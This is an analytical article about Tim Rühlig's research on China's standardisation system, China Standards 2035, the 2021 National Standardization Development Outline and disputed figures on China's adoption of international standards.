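# Tim Rühlig on China Standards 2035 and China's standardisation strategy

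## How China makes technical standards, and how Rühlig studies it

Technical standards, such as USB and those behind Wi-Fi, are specifications that let products from different makers work together or meet a shared level of safety or quality. Company engineers write most of them, and they rarely attract much notice outside those companies, but China's leadership regards them as a matter of national strategy. In 2018 China's standards agency and the Chinese Academy of Engineering began a research project on the subject, China Standards 2035, and in October 2021 the Communist Party and the government issued an official strategy, the National Standardization Development Outline.

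Western writers disagree about what China wants from technical standards. The Diplomat's *China's Standards 2035 Project Could Result in a Technological Cold War* (2021) describes a "pursuit to dominate the international standards stage". Sceptics reply that a standard is useful only if competitors agree to adopt it, so standards are a poor way to dominate. Tim Rühlig, a European political scientist, agrees with the sceptics that China does not dominate and that its growing influence is a natural result of its growing capacity to innovate. But he also thinks that the Chinese state plays a role in standard-setting that Western states do not, and that this carries risks. He set out the argument most fully in *Transatlantic tech de-risking from China* (2023), his June testimony to a commission of the US Congress.

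Rühlig wrote his doctoral thesis at Frankfurt University on Chinese foreign policy before turning to standards. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2019), he joined the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, a think tank in Stockholm, in 2018. While there he wrote a 2020 study of Chinese standardisation for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens, and a 2021 report for the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China. He then worked at the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) until August 2024, spending part of that time on secondment to the advisory hub of the European Commission's president. Bruegel's *Tim Rühlig*, a profile on the Brussels think tank's website, lists his current post as senior analyst at the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), an agency of the European Union. His recent work there extends well beyond standards and includes EUISS's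 *China* (2026), a paper he wrote with Alicia García-Herrero on the country's economic weaknesses and the leverage they give Europe.

### What a technical standard is

The World Trade Organization (WTO) defines a standard as a document, approved by a recognised body, that sets out rules or characteristics for products and "with which compliance is not mandatory". A manufacturer may ignore a standard, but a product built to some other specification works only in isolation. As more products connect to one another, such a product can find a niche market at best.

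Law can add to this commercial pressure. Regulators often cite a standard as one accepted way to meet a legal requirement, so a firm that follows it can expect to pass, while a firm that does something else has to prove that it meets the requirement. Under WTO agreements, international standards are also a benchmark for judging whether a country's product rules are a legitimate exception or a barrier to trade. According to Rühlig, standards and the related technical regulations affect around 80% of world trade.

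A formal standard is one that a recognised standards body has adopted through its own procedure. The three main international bodies are ISO for general matters, the IEC for electrical technology and the ITU, a United Nations agency, for telecommunications. A de facto standard prevails without such a procedure because one product or supplier dominates a market. Microsoft's Windows, for example, dominates computer operating systems, so makers of other software have to fit in with it. A single large project can also establish de facto standards. The high-speed railway from Jakarta to Bandung in Indonesia follows Chinese technical standards because a Chinese company builds it and a Chinese state bank lends the money.

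Chinese influence is easier to measure in formal standards than in de facto ones. Formal standardisation produces records of proposals, committee posts and votes, and rival engineers can object during the process. Nobody keeps a register of de facto standards. Rühlig considers their spread through Chinese projects abroad by far the most worrying development for Europe and the United States, though he has fewer figures for it than for any other.

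### The European and American systems

Rühlig measures China against an "ideal type", a simplified model drawn from European and American practice. In this model, standards are voluntary, and the private sector writes them for a common technical purpose in a process open to everyone. International industry consortia in information and communication technology come close to the model in who takes part. By the figures he cites, equipment vendors and other commercial entities make up 93.6% of participants and government agencies 0.2%. He grants that real standard-setting has always been more competitive than the model suggests, with companies and countries racing to submit their own proposals first.

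Europe and America both have private standard-setting, but they organise it differently. In the European Union, each member state recognises a few national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany. These sit below three European organisations, CEN, CENELEC (for electrical technology) and ETSI (for telecommunications). A national standard that contradicts a European one automatically loses its validity. CEN and CENELEC also have agreements that tie their work to ISO and the IEC. CENELEC, for instance, goes to the IEC first when it wants a new standard, and close to 80% of its standards are identical to IEC ones. The European Commission can ask the European organisations for a standard to support a particular law, but the standard remains voluntary.

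The United States has almost 300 accredited standards organisations. Several may work on the same problem and publish contradictory standards, and market competition then determines which one prevails. The American National Standards Institute represents the country in ISO and the IEC but has no authority over the other organisations, many of which consider themselves international bodies.

Public money alone does not set China apart, because the European and American systems also receive it. DIN gets around 10% of its budget from public authorities. In 2023 the US government set aside $1.24 billion for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does research and promotes American standards and has no European equivalent. Rühlig remarks that in this respect the American system is more state-led than the European one.

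### China's system since 2018

For decades Chinese standards came only from committees inside state institutions, under a national ministry or a local government. Companies took part, but many of the resulting documents were mandatory, so they were not standards under the WTO definition. The government announced a reform in March 2015, and a new Standardization Law replaced the 1989 one on 1 January 2018. The new law kept the state committees and added a second tier in which industry associations and individual companies issue their own standards.

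| Tier | Type of standard | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | National | The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), part of the market regulator SAMR | Mandatory or voluntary |
| State | Sector | Specialised ministries, such as the one for industry and information technology | Almost all voluntary |
| State | Local | Local governments | Voluntary |
| Market | Association | Industry associations | Voluntary |
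| Market | Enterprise | Single companies | Applies within the company |

Rühlig reports that the number of mandatory national standards, shown in the first row, fell from roughly 10,000 before the reform to a little over 2,000. He reads this as a general loosening of control by the party-state, his term for the Communist Party and the government taken together. But he stresses that officials and buyers in China still treat many voluntary national standards as mandatory, and that public procurement and binding regulations often refer to them. A firm that wants to sell to the state may therefore have noticed less change than one would expect from the numbers.

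The committees that write national and sector standards look much like committees elsewhere. Their members include private and state-owned companies, research institutes, regulators, testing bodies and consumer organisations. The state's advantage comes from the secretariat, which organises a committee's work. A research institute within a ministry often hosts the secretariat, so the ministry can influence the agenda from the start and does not need to outvote other members later.

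Local standards are officially meant to meet particular local needs, but local authorities use them for their own purposes. If only a city's own suppliers manufacture to its standard, and its officials treat the standard as compulsory, outsiders cannot sell there. This is state influence, but it divides the national market that the central government wants to build.

Association standards matter most for Rühlig's argument, because on paper the party-state has very little control over them. Any body registered as a non-governmental organisation with the Ministry of Civil Affairs may issue them without a further licence. The number of associations doing so has grown quickly, and Rühlig calls these the most dynamic type of standard in China. Yet European and Chinese practitioners have told him in private that officials steer the work. An association's standard carries more weight if a national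 regulation refers to it, if a state institution asked for it, or if the association was among those the state licensed during a pilot period before 2018. Many associations can write a standard for the same product, and official endorsement strongly influences whose standard counts. Practitioners also report that state bodies hint informally at which standards an association might like to develop.

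The state has the least influence over enterprise standards. The authorities encourage companies to declare their internal standards, which gives officials an overview of what is on the market. Since 2018 they have also run a "top runner" competition, with national and regional versions, that awards prizes to the company standards they judge best. The prizes create no obligations, but they show an industry what the government would like to see more of.

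Many municipalities also pay firms to write standards. In March 2022 Chaoyang, a district of Beijing, offered up to 30,000 yuan for a contribution to an international standard, and payments elsewhere have reached 1 million yuan. Rühlig notes that paying per contribution gives firms a reason to split one proposal into several, which increases the number of submissions without improving them. Caps on the subsidies partly limit this.

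### From "state-driven" to "state-centric"

Rühlig has changed how he describes this system. In the 2020 study he called it "state-driven". The abstract of *China, Europe and the New Power Competition over Technical Standards* (2021), a policy brief for the Swedish institute, uses "state-directed". By December 2021, in *The Shape of Things to Come*, the report for the European Chamber, he had settled on the description he has used since, that the reform took China from a "state-controlled" to a "state-centric" system.

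The newer term, "state-centric", distinguishes between who writes a standard and who influences which standards get written and which of them matter, which "state-driven" does not. Under state control, state institutions did both. In a state-centric system, industry does much of the writing, and companies and associations compete with one another, but they also consider how officials will respond, since officials can endorse, cite, reward or ignore the result. *China's rise as a standards power*, a chapter by Clingendael, the Dutch institute of international relations, describes the reform in similar terms. It calls the new model "orchestration", with the government as facilitator and coordinator and no longer the sole decision-maker. That word is milder than Rühlig's and gives less sense of officials pressuring people in private, but the two accounts agree on the basic structure.

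Rühlig traces this steering to a different idea of what standards are for. In the Western model, a good standard is available and accepted everywhere, and how demanding it is for manufacturers is secondary. The Chinese party-state uses standards to carry out industrial policy, which in the past sometimes meant keeping foreign goods out. Today, in Rühlig's account, it mainly wants to raise the quality of Chinese products and move the country's firms into more profitable kinds of manufacturing, now that growth has slowed and cheap labour gives China less of an advantage. On this view, a demanding standard is good because it forces manufacturers to improve. The top runner prizes fit this view, since it would be odd to reward the best standard if all that mattered was that everybody used the same one.

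Rühlig supports the thesis with a count of the experts registered for standards work in China. Private Chinese companies employ 27.98% of them, and joint ventures and wholly foreign-owned firms together employ about 6%. He takes the low private share as a sign of the party-state's influence. The same data allow a more cautious reading, since private companies are the largest single group, ahead of state-owned enterprises at 25.31%. The state's share is larger only if it also includes research institutions (13.84%) and government agencies (6.21%), which bring it to about 45%, and the count cannot show how far research institutions act for their ministries.

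"State-centric" is also a broad term. Almost any contact between an association and an official can count as steering, and it is not obvious what evidence would show that the label no longer fits. One possibility would be a large number of association standards that succeeded in the market without any official backing.

### Rühlig's evidence

Anyone who reads Chinese can consult some of Rühlig's sources: the law, the government's reform plans and local authorities' subsidy notices. His more distinctive material comes from unnamed standards officials and practitioners, whom he interviewed mostly in 2019. For China Standards 2035, for example, he cites conversations with Chinese standardisation officials in September and October 2019, together with documents he obtained privately. Chinese officials would probably not talk without anonymity, but it prevents readers from checking what they said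 or judging how well placed they were. The 2019 interviews also cover the new system less than two years after the law took effect.

The other main source is a survey of European Chamber member companies, which Rühlig followed up with in-depth interviews. Firms said how important various kinds of participant were in the Chinese committees they sat on. State institutions came first, followed by Chinese research institutions and then state-owned enterprises, with private and foreign firms well behind. The firms also described the obstacles they faced, which Rühlig sorted into nine kinds, including limits on voting rights, high participation fees and hidden political agendas.

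These are the views of European companies, collected by a body with an interest in the matter. When the report came out, the European Chamber (2021) promised to keep pressing the Chinese authorities for equal access to standard-setting. Rühlig has some connection to the European side too. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Tim Rühlig*, an author profile from his years in Stockholm, lists him as a member of the China Task Force of CEN and CENELEC. None of this makes the answers wrong, and a company that has spent years on a Chinese committee knows things that no published document records. But one of the nine obstacles is exclusion from the informal coordination around the committees. If officials steer Chinese industry mainly through quiet conversations, as Rühlig believes, his European respondents were mostly absent from them. For that part of the argument, and above all for the claim that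 the state steers the associations, he depends on the interviews.

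## The China Standards 2035 project: a master plan or a reform proposal?

China Standards 2035 began in early 2018, just as the new Standardization Law took effect, and ran for about two years. SAC, the national standards agency, started it with the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Universities and research institutes also took part, according to KAN (2021), a German body for workplace safety and standards. The participants presented their findings to the State Council, China's cabinet, in early 2020. They had considered, among other things, how the standards system could support political objectives. The full report was still unpublished when Western writers began to comment on it that spring, so they had to infer its contents.

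Rühlig's interviews and private documents gave him better access than most. His study for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, *Technical Standardisation* (2020), described the project as a weak agency's attempt to push through a reform that would take some authority from more powerful parts of the state.

### Three recommendations and their opponents

One of the three main recommendations in Rühlig's study was to cut the five types of Chinese standard to two or three. Ministries issue sector standards and local governments issue local ones, so both had reason to expect their standards to be cut. Ministries would lose a way to shape their industries without going through SAC, and cities would lose a way to keep out suppliers from elsewhere. SAC would gain because more of the state's standards would pass through it, and companies that sell across provinces would also gain.

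The project also recommended deeper integration with ISO and the IEC. SAC represents China in both, whereas the industry ministry represents it in the ITU, so this would have made SAC's seats more valuable. It would also have left ministries and provinces less room to set different requirements wherever a Chinese standard was identical to an ISO one, and foreign manufacturers would have had less to change before selling in China.

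The remaining recommendation was that the authorities supervise industry associations more closely while also building up strong ones, two aims that are in tension. Closer supervision would give officials more control over bodies that formally need no licence, while strong associations could take work away from the committees that ministries host, and probably from small associations as well. The proposal was only partly liberal, because it would have given industry a larger role in writing standards and officials more oversight, which is close to what Rühlig means by "state-centric".

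As evidence that SAC was weak, Rühlig noted that it had some 70 to 80 officials, while Shandong province alone had more than 400 people working on standards. An agency of that size could not simply order ministries and provinces to give up powers. He thought full adoption of the recommendations unlikely and advised the European Union to help SAC push the agenda. He saw the unfinished reform as a "window of opportunity" for Europe to influence how China makes standards.

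The headcount is only weak evidence of a contest, because it compares officials at a central agency with provincial staff who may do quite different work. SAC also belongs to a regulator with the rank of a ministry, and a small office can achieve a lot if the leadership supports it. Later events are better evidence. Rühlig told the US commission in 2023 that some of the results had been controversial within the party-state, and that the cut to two types had been left out of the Outline. If the leadership had drawn up the project as a master plan, its main administrative proposal would probably not have failed.

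Carnegie Endowment (2021) described the project in similar terms, as multiyear research and part of the reform that had been giving industry a larger role since 2014. The Diplomat, by contrast, wrote in September 2021 that the Chinese leadership had conceived the project because it saw "immense political and economic value" in setting standards. Both accounts could be true, since leaders can want influence over standards and still leave the drafting to an agency with interests of its own. But The Diplomat's account implies that the recommendations should have become policy fairly smoothly, whereas on Rühlig's account they first had to get past the ministries.

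### The "masterplan" reading

Rühlig's study came out in March 2020, a few weeks before China Standards 2035 made headlines. There was already a good deal of commentary on China and standards, and the study responded to it. In January, Seaman (2020) had argued in *China and the New Geopolitics of Technical Standardization* that China worked inside the existing international bodies while also developing a parallel track centred on itself. In March, Bowen (2020), in *Beijing's Promotion of PRC Technical Standards*, gave evidence to a hearing on China's promotion of "alternative global norms and standards", held by the commission that Rühlig would address three years later.

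The project became widely known in April 2020, when Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, the founders of the consultancy Horizon Advisory, published *China's next plan to dominate international tech standards* (2020) on the technology site TechCrunch on 11 April. They presented China Standards 2035 as the successor to Made in China 2025, the 2015 industrial programme that had already alarmed Western governments. They acknowledged that its specifics were unpublished but thought its intent was "already evident". Their evidence was a different document, the Chinese standards authorities' list of main tasks for 2020, and the two years of planning behind it. They found instructions in the list to "seize the opportunity" created by COVID-19, to spread an authoritarian system of information and to capture the industrial Internet of Things, the networks that connect factory equipment. They concluded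 that the Communist Party "weaponizes" standards and that other countries should compete with safer ones.

Similar articles followed within weeks. The Hinrich Foundation's *China aims to strengthen its global influence through standards setting* (2020), dated 28 April, called standards a primary arena in which trade, technological and "even philosophical" pre-eminence was taking shape. In June, the Los Angeles Times opinion piece *How the West could win a technological 'shadow war' with China* (2020) cited the 2020 work plan as proof that China meant to promote its own global rules for emerging technologies. It argued that Western governments did not need "a heavy hand" because small fixes could keep the system fair and transparent.

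Rühlig addressed this reading in his 2023 testimony, where he listed three texts as examples of observers seeing a new "masterplan" after Made in China 2025. One was a Horizon Advisory report by de La Bruyère and Picarsic. Another was a 2020 Financial Times article by James Kynge and Nian Liu, *From AI to facial recognition*, whose subtitle describes China as "setting the rules in new tech". The third was a 2021 text from the Office of Private Sector, the part of the FBI that deals with companies. Its title states that the plan "seeks to dominate standards for emerging, disruptive technologies, and ICT global marketplace".

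Horizon Advisory's method is the weak point in the argument. A one-year work plan shows what the standards authorities hoped to do that year, including abroad, but not what a separate research project had recommended. A reader of the plan would not learn that the project proposed to abolish whole types of standard, or that ministries might object.

But the ambition that worried these writers was real, and it was older than the project. Fuchs (2024), in *Cooperation and Contestation*, a lecture on China's role in standardisation, points out that in 2015 the State Council set the goal of making China a "world standards power" by 2020. The State Council's plan for 2016 to 2020, which Rühlig cites, aimed for China to take part in at least half of all international standard-setting work and to use construction projects abroad to export Chinese standards. The state did want more influence, as these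 writers believed, but they were wrong to treat China Standards 2035 as the plan for getting it. Rühlig's account of a contested reform is also only partly reassuring, because ministries and provinces may fight over who writes standards at home and still agree that the rest of the world should use Chinese ones.

### The sceptics

The best-known reply was Naomi Wilson's *China Standards 2035 and the Plan for World Domination* (2020), a Council on Foreign Relations post subtitled "Don't Believe China's Hype". Wilson argued that standards bodies accept proposals by consensus among engineers, and that companies then choose which standards to use. The number of Chinese proposals had sometimes seemed to overwhelm working groups, she wrote, but some were not really standards contributions, and officials in Washington had mistaken quantity for quality. She thought it far-fetched that China could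 "swindle the world's best engineers" into adopting voluntary standards that favoured it, and do so again each time the technology changed.

China's record offers some support for this. LeidenAsiaCentre's *China's Role in Digital Standards for Emerging Technologies* (2021) notes that two earlier Chinese standards, TD-SCDMA for mobile networks and WAPI for wireless security, were never widely adopted internationally.

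Wilson worked for the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of technology companies. These companies gain from a single set of global standards and had reason to fear a political split. That does not make her description of consensus wrong, but a bigger weakness in her argument is that consensus protects a company only in bodies where it has a seat. Her argument does not apply to a railway or telephone network that a Chinese company builds abroad to Chinese specifications, and it would not apply to a new standards body with few Western members.

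Wilson still expected a government plan and thought it would be mostly bluster: "part inspirational, part aspirational, and part chest-puffing propaganda". She compared it to Made in China 2025, which she considered more of a "pre-game motivational speech than a directive". Rühlig, by contrast, took the recommendations seriously as policy but doubted that SAC could get them all adopted.

In his testimony Rühlig also counts Alexander Chipman Koty among the sceptics, but this overstates Koty's scepticism. Koty's article, China Briefing's *What is the China Standards 2035 Plan*, first appeared in May 2020 on a site run by a firm that advises foreign investors. Its opening describes an "ambitious plan to write global standards for the next generation of technology". Koty links the project to Made in China 2025 through a popular saying among Chinese policymakers, which puts companies that write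 standards in the first tier, those that develop technology in the second and those that only manufacture in the third. On this view, Made in China 2025 was meant to produce the second-tier companies and China Standards 2035 the first-tier ones. China also had a financial motive, because it paid the second most of any country in technology licensing fees and wanted to become a net recipient.

Some of the article does support Rühlig's view. Koty expected Beijing to make domestic standards more consistent before it turned to the rest of the world, because local authorities applied them so differently. He also did not think the plan would necessarily shut out foreign companies. He named AQSIQ, China's quality inspection agency, as the project's leader, while Rühlig names SAC. The discrepancy is small, since SAC came under AQSIQ until a 2018 reorganisation moved it to the market regulator.

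Others repeated Koty's opening more than his qualifications. He had written that the plan would "lay out a blueprint for China's government" and its leading technology companies. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg used the same phrase in *Chinese Influence on Emerging Technology Standards Being Explored*, a notice about a request for comments from the US standards institute NIST. *China Standards 2035*, an opinion piece in the South China Morning Post, gave the end of 2020 as the blueprint's publication date. The official strategy came out in October 2021, under another name.

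### The Belt and Road Regional Standards Forum

One of the project's proposals, a BRI Regional Standards Forum, does not fit well with the idea of a modest domestic reform. The Forum was named after the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. According to Rühlig, it would have registered as a non-governmental organisation and admitted standards experts from Belt and Road countries. Members would have coordinated before ISO and IEC meetings and written their own regional standards. He told the commission that this would have created an alternative institution and undermined the existing ones. His December 2021 report called the Forum a "China-dominated" international body. The Outline omits the Forum, but Rühlig does not think the idea has been abandoned.

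A regional standards body does not necessarily threaten the international system. CEN and CENELEC also coordinate among their members and write regional standards, but their agreements with ISO and the IEC keep most of CENELEC's standards, and about a third of CEN's, identical to international ones. The Forum's effect on the international system would have depended largely on whether it accepted similar agreements. If it had only prepared common positions for ISO meetings, it would have been a voting bloc, which competitors would have disliked but which would have left ISO in place. If it had issued competing standards for countries that buy their railways and power grids from China, ISO would have mattered less in those countries.

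Rühlig's evidence for the proposal again comes from private documents and interviews with Chinese standards officials, which his note dates to September and October 2019, about five months before his 2020 study. Yet the study does not mention the Forum. The dates may refer only to the interviews, and he may have received the documents later, or his sources may have asked him to wait. A European official who read the study in 2020 and followed its advice to help SAC push the agenda would not have learned from it that the agenda might include a rival to ISO.

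His account has some independent support. Daniel Fuchs of Humboldt University in Berlin lists the Forum among China's plans and describes it as "put on halt". He also quotes an unnamed representative of a European standards body, who said that China wanted its own Belt and Road forum but that "we don't see that happening yet". Neither source gives details of how the Forum would have worked.

No such body has appeared since. Ifri's *Technical Standards, Soft Connectivity and China's Belt and Road* counts 108 Chinese cooperation agreements on standards with 65 partners and describes them as a "patchwork" of mostly separate deals. Clingendael concludes from the same pattern that China is not trying to build a unified regional system and would rather change the existing system from within. This seems right about what China does, but it is a less reliable guide to what Chinese officials want,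 because the Forum proposal suggests that at least some of them had considered a regional system.

China also pursues regional cooperation without a forum. SESEC, a project through which European institutions keep a standards expert in China, reported on a life sciences workshop in Shenzhen with the theme "Jointly developing regional standards for the Belt and Road Initiative". More than 200 people attended, and an official of the market regulator spoke. SESEC's *China Releases the BRICS Action Plan on Trade Development* records that in April 2025 the BRICS countries, a group of emerging economies that includes China, released a plan for cooperation on standards. Neither the workshop nor the plan amounts to a rival standards body.

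### Whether Europe should still support the agenda

China Standards 2035 would probably have loosened control at home and created difficulties abroad. Fewer types of standard and stronger associations would have helped foreign companies in China, but would also have made Chinese industry a better-organised competitor in ISO and the IEC. The Forum would have extended the domestic model, since it too was to be formally non-governmental but, if Rühlig is right about Chinese dominance, close to the state in practice.

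The contest among Chinese agencies explains some outcomes better than others. Ministries and provinces had an obvious reason to resist the cut in types of standards, because they would have lost powers. They had no such reason to resist a forum for foreign experts, and Rühlig did not tell the commission who had objected to it. The EU cannot assume that opponents inside China will stop the proposals it dislikes, because on the evidence so far they are at least as likely to stop the ones it wants.

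For this reason the 2020 advice no longer holds in its original form, since supporting SAC's whole agenda would have meant supporting the Forum. But the EU could still back the recommendations for simpler domestic rules and closer ties to ISO and the IEC while opposing a rival body. By December 2021 Rühlig's advice was much closer to this. He urged European governments to insist on reciprocity and to make the case for their system to "a diverse set of actors in China", which is broader than helping one agency. He also urged them to keep offering support for a "Beijing" and a "Shanghai" agreement, names that recall the Vienna and Frankfurt agreements linking CEN and CENELEC to ISO and the IEC. He asked the Chinese government to simplify its domestic system and adopt more international standards without changes.

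Some European practitioners take a similar view. The representative who told Fuchs about the Forum wanted to "keep the international system attractive" to China so that it would not go its own way. A German colleague recalled that people had first wanted to shut the Chinese out completely, and were then horrified when the Chinese began "doing their own thing". By this argument, the Forum is a reason to cooperate more with SAC, as long as the cooperation concerns ISO and the IEC. This is a reasonable bet, but it depends on China finding the existing bodies more useful than a new one, which outsiders only partly control.

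### The project in recent European accounts

More than five years after the research ended, many writers still describe China Standards 2035 as a strategy. The most prominent example is *Standardisation with Chinese Characteristics?* (Ferreira Gomes, Okano-Heijmans et al., 2025), the Clingendael report that contains the chapter on China's rise as a standards power. The report calls China Standards 2035 a "comprehensive" strategy that China made public in 2018 and adopted in 2021 through the Outline. It also credits China Standards 2035, the Belt and Road and similar initiatives with enabling China to align companies, state institutions and diplomacy behind a common aim.

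Rühlig says that China developed the Outline in response to the project's recommendation, and LeidenAsiaCentre reported in 2021 that the government was drafting its strategy on the basis of the research. But "adopted" wrongly suggests that the Outline took over the whole project. The claim that the project aligned state institutions is harder to defend, because they disagreed about its recommendations.

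The label matters less than it might because the Clingendael chapter is more careful than the introduction. The chapter describes a government that coordinates industry and a country that works mostly through existing bodies, and Rühlig would agree with much of that. But busy readers may never reach it. The Dutch foreign ministry funded the report for Dutch ministries to use, and CKN's two-page summary, *Standardisation with Chinese Characteristics?* (2025), repeats the claim about alignment but omits the finding that China does not aim to replace the international system. An official who has read only the summary would have little reason to ask what each Chinese agency wants, which is the useful question for anyone planning to negotiate with SAC.

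The older framing also persists elsewhere. ORCA's *Shaping Next Generation Technology*, from an Indian research group, still presents the project as the follow-up to Made in China 2025. The European standards bodies also still use the name. SESEC's *Recent China's Standardization Development*, a set of slides from April 2026, lists China Standards 2035 first among its general priorities and "Standardization Reform" as a separate item, although according to Rühlig the project was a proposal for that reform. The slides also list supporting the cooperation agreement between SAC and the European standards organisations as one of SESEC's purposes.

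## The 2021 Outline: what became official strategy

The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the National Standardization Development Outline on 10 October 2021. It has 35 articles in nine chapters and applies to every region and government department. Unlike the China Standards 2035 report, the Outline is public. SESEC's *Outline for National Standardization Development* (2021) is a full, unofficial English translation.

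### Aims, targets and technologies

The leadership wanted four changes by 2025. Government and market would have equal weight in supplying standards, where government had led before. Standards would serve the whole economy and society instead of mainly industry and trade. Domestic and international work would support each other, and quality would count for more than quantity. Four numerical targets came with these aims:

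- China would convert more than 85% of international standards into domestic ones.
- A national standard would take less than 18 months to develop, on average.
- More than 50% of research projects in key common technologies and applied science would also produce research for standards.
- The country would have more than 50 "national technical standard innovation bases".

The Outline sets no numerical targets for 2035. By then China should have a system that is market-driven and, in SESEC's translation, "government-led". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates the latter term as "government-guided", which is closer to the Chinese. The Outline uses *zhudao* (to lead or dominate) for the government's old role and *yindao* (to guide) for its future one. Rühlig draws much the same distinction between "state-controlled" and "state-centric".

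The Outline's long list of priority technologies begins with AI, quantum information and biotechnology, as fields for research on standards. In big data, blockchain, new energy, new materials and several other fields, the leadership wants research, standard-setting and commercial promotion to proceed at the same time. It also wants key standards for smart ships, high-speed railways, new energy vehicles, connected cars and robots, and safety standards for driverless vehicles and biomedical research. But the Outline also covers elderly care, funerals and rural toilets, so a technology's inclusion is not by itself a sign of geopolitical ambition.

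### Rühlig's reading beside the text

Rühlig told the US commission that the Outline gives international standard-setting equal weight with domestic work. The actual wording is a little weaker. Domestic and international work are meant to promote each other, and the word "equally" is used only for government and market. Only one of the nine chapters, with three articles, is mainly about international work. Rühlig is right about the direction of change, but most of the Outline is a domestic programme.

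Rühlig's other points follow the Outline's text closely. Article 28 calls for laws and policies that refer to standards, and for more use of advanced standards in certification, government procurement and market access. European regulators cite standards too, but in China more citations would also give officials and buyers a firmer basis for treating voluntary standards as compulsory, which they already do.

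Rühlig also notes that standards will extend to administration and "social governance" for the first time. Article 18 covers court trials, legal services, credit information and grid management, in which local authorities divide neighbourhoods into small units and assign staff to each. These rules concern both political control and routine office procedure. They govern how officials work and are not standards in the WTO's sense.

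Article 24 states briefly that the authorities will ensure the participation of foreign-invested companies in writing standards "according to law". Rühlig connects this with the Foreign Investment Law, which had already promised them a more open system.

Both the state tier and the market tier remain, but the leadership wants to "greatly increase" the share of standards developed by the market and to have a way for these to become government standards. Article 34 affirms the party's overall leadership, which is a standard formula. More practically, it also makes standardisation part of how the party-state evaluates the performance of local governments. Provincial officials therefore have a personal reason to produce results that their superiors can count.

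### What the Outline left out

The Outline includes neither the cut in the types of standard nor the Belt and Road forum that the research project proposed. Article 25 keeps national, sector and local standards and calls only for better coordination among them and an end to local protectionism. Article 22 calls for cooperation and information sharing on the Belt and Road, and for dialogue with the BRICS countries and APEC, the Asia-Pacific forum.

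Rühlig takes the omissions to mean that the proposals had not yet won consensus within the party-state, and he thinks they could return. Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson (2021) support his claim about the lack of consensus in *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy*, a Carnegie Endowment article. They report "fierce resistance" from ministries and local standards bureaus that expected to lose their powers. But they also quote one of Rühlig's interviews, so the two accounts may not be fully independent.

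The idea that the proposals are only delayed is harder to test, because it sets no deadline. SESEC's *China Charts 15th Five-Year Plan, Prioritizing Tech, Green Growth, and Opening Up*, a summary of the national plan for 2026 to 2030, mentions neither a cut in the types of standards nor a regional forum. That omission is consistent with the proposals still lacking support, but also with the leadership having dropped them. The problem behind the cut remains, though. The new plan again calls for better coordinated national standards to help unify the domestic market, which would hardly be necessary if local standards no longer divided it.

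### Counting adoption: 21% or 88.9%?

In 2023, Rühlig called the 85% target "far from reality". He cited an estimate by the consultancy Rhodium Group and the business federation BusinessEurope that China's adoption rate had fallen from 69% in 1998 to 21% in 2017. Yet the market regulator put the rate at 88.9% at the end of 2025, according to China Daily's *Conversion rate of intl standards hits 88.9%* (2026). Eight years of reform could hardly explain such a large gap, so the two figures probably measure different things.

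The Outline's 85% adoption target is a share of international standards. Sheehan and colleagues describe it as aligning 85% of China's domestic standards with international ones, which would be far more demanding. Suppose a country considers 1,000 international standards relevant and has converted 890 of them, while its own catalogue contains 4,000 standards. It has converted 89% of the relevant international standards, but only about 22% of its national standards have an international origin.

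If each international standard China adopted in 2025 became one national standard, adoptions made up about 31% of the national standards issued that year. The regulator said that China had adopted 1,510 international standards during 2025 at the 5 February 2026 briefing where it also announced the 88.9%. Zhang and Li (2026), in *2025年发布国标同比增56% 突破产业链关键技术瓶颈21项*, a state television report on the same briefing, give the number of national standards issued in 2025 as 4,929.

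The share of international standards in a national catalogue can also fall even if the country keeps them all. If 69 of a country's 100 standards come from international bodies and it then writes 229 more of its own, the share drops to 21%. Rühlig quotes the fall from 69% to 21% without explaining how the two organisations counted, so this may or may not be what happened. Earlier figures also conflict. Gong and Zhang (2025), in *China's Evolution in International Standardization*, a background paper for the World Bank, put the conversion rate at 38% in 2001, the year China joined the WTO. It is unlikely that the rate really fell from 69% to 38% in three years, just as China was preparing to join.

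| Year | Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 69% | Rhodium Group and BusinessEurope, cited by Rühlig | Adoption rate, method not explained |
| 2001 | 38% | Gong and Zhang | Conversion rate |
| 2017 | 21% | Rhodium Group and BusinessEurope, cited by Rühlig | Adoption rate, method not explained |
| 2025 | 88.9% | Market regulator, reported by China Daily | International standards converted into domestic ones |
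| 2025 | About 31% | Calculated from the regulator's figures | International standards adopted that year, relative to national standards issued |

The result also depends on whether officials count only Chinese standards identical to the international text or include modified versions. They can leave out international standards they consider irrelevant to China, or count a Chinese standard based on an edition that ISO has since replaced. They also use separate measures for particular purposes. SAMR's *以标准提升牵引设备更新和消费品以旧换新行动方案* (2024), a plan to promote the replacement of old equipment and consumer goods, set a target of 96% "consistency" with international standards in key consumer products.

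So the 85% target may have been achievable despite the figure for 2017. Most of the standards that apply to foreign manufacturers in China may still have no international equivalent, so the official 88.9% does not show that these manufacturers now meet familiar requirements there. Rühlig also cites the European Chamber, whose observation is more useful to them than either percentage. The Chamber observed that the share of new Chinese standards based on international ones rose slightly after 2017, although the longer trend was downward, and that some of these standards differed from the international originals.

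### Why China might adopt few international standards

Rühlig offers two explanations for China's low adoption of international standards despite its growing activity at ISO and the IEC. The first is that China wants influence in these bodies but does not accept their merit as institutions, so it uses them as instruments and ignores their standards at home when that suits it. The second, more mundane explanation is that SAC tries to keep the number of national standards fairly low, so committees have to choose which ones to put forward. They prefer to write their own because drafting a standard takes more work than adopting one and so protects more jobs.

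These explanations predict different patterns. If China uses international bodies only as instruments, it should readily adopt the standards its own engineers wrote there and avoid those that help foreign competitors, especially in industries it wants to protect. If committees are protecting their work, adoption should be low even for unstrategic products such as pipe fittings, and even where a Chinese expert led the international project. Comparing adoption across committees, with identical and modified standards counted separately, could show which explanation fits better. It would also help to see what happened if adopted standards no longer counted against a committee's allowance. Committees that had been guarding their places would adopt more, but a leadership that wanted to keep certain standards out would still do so.

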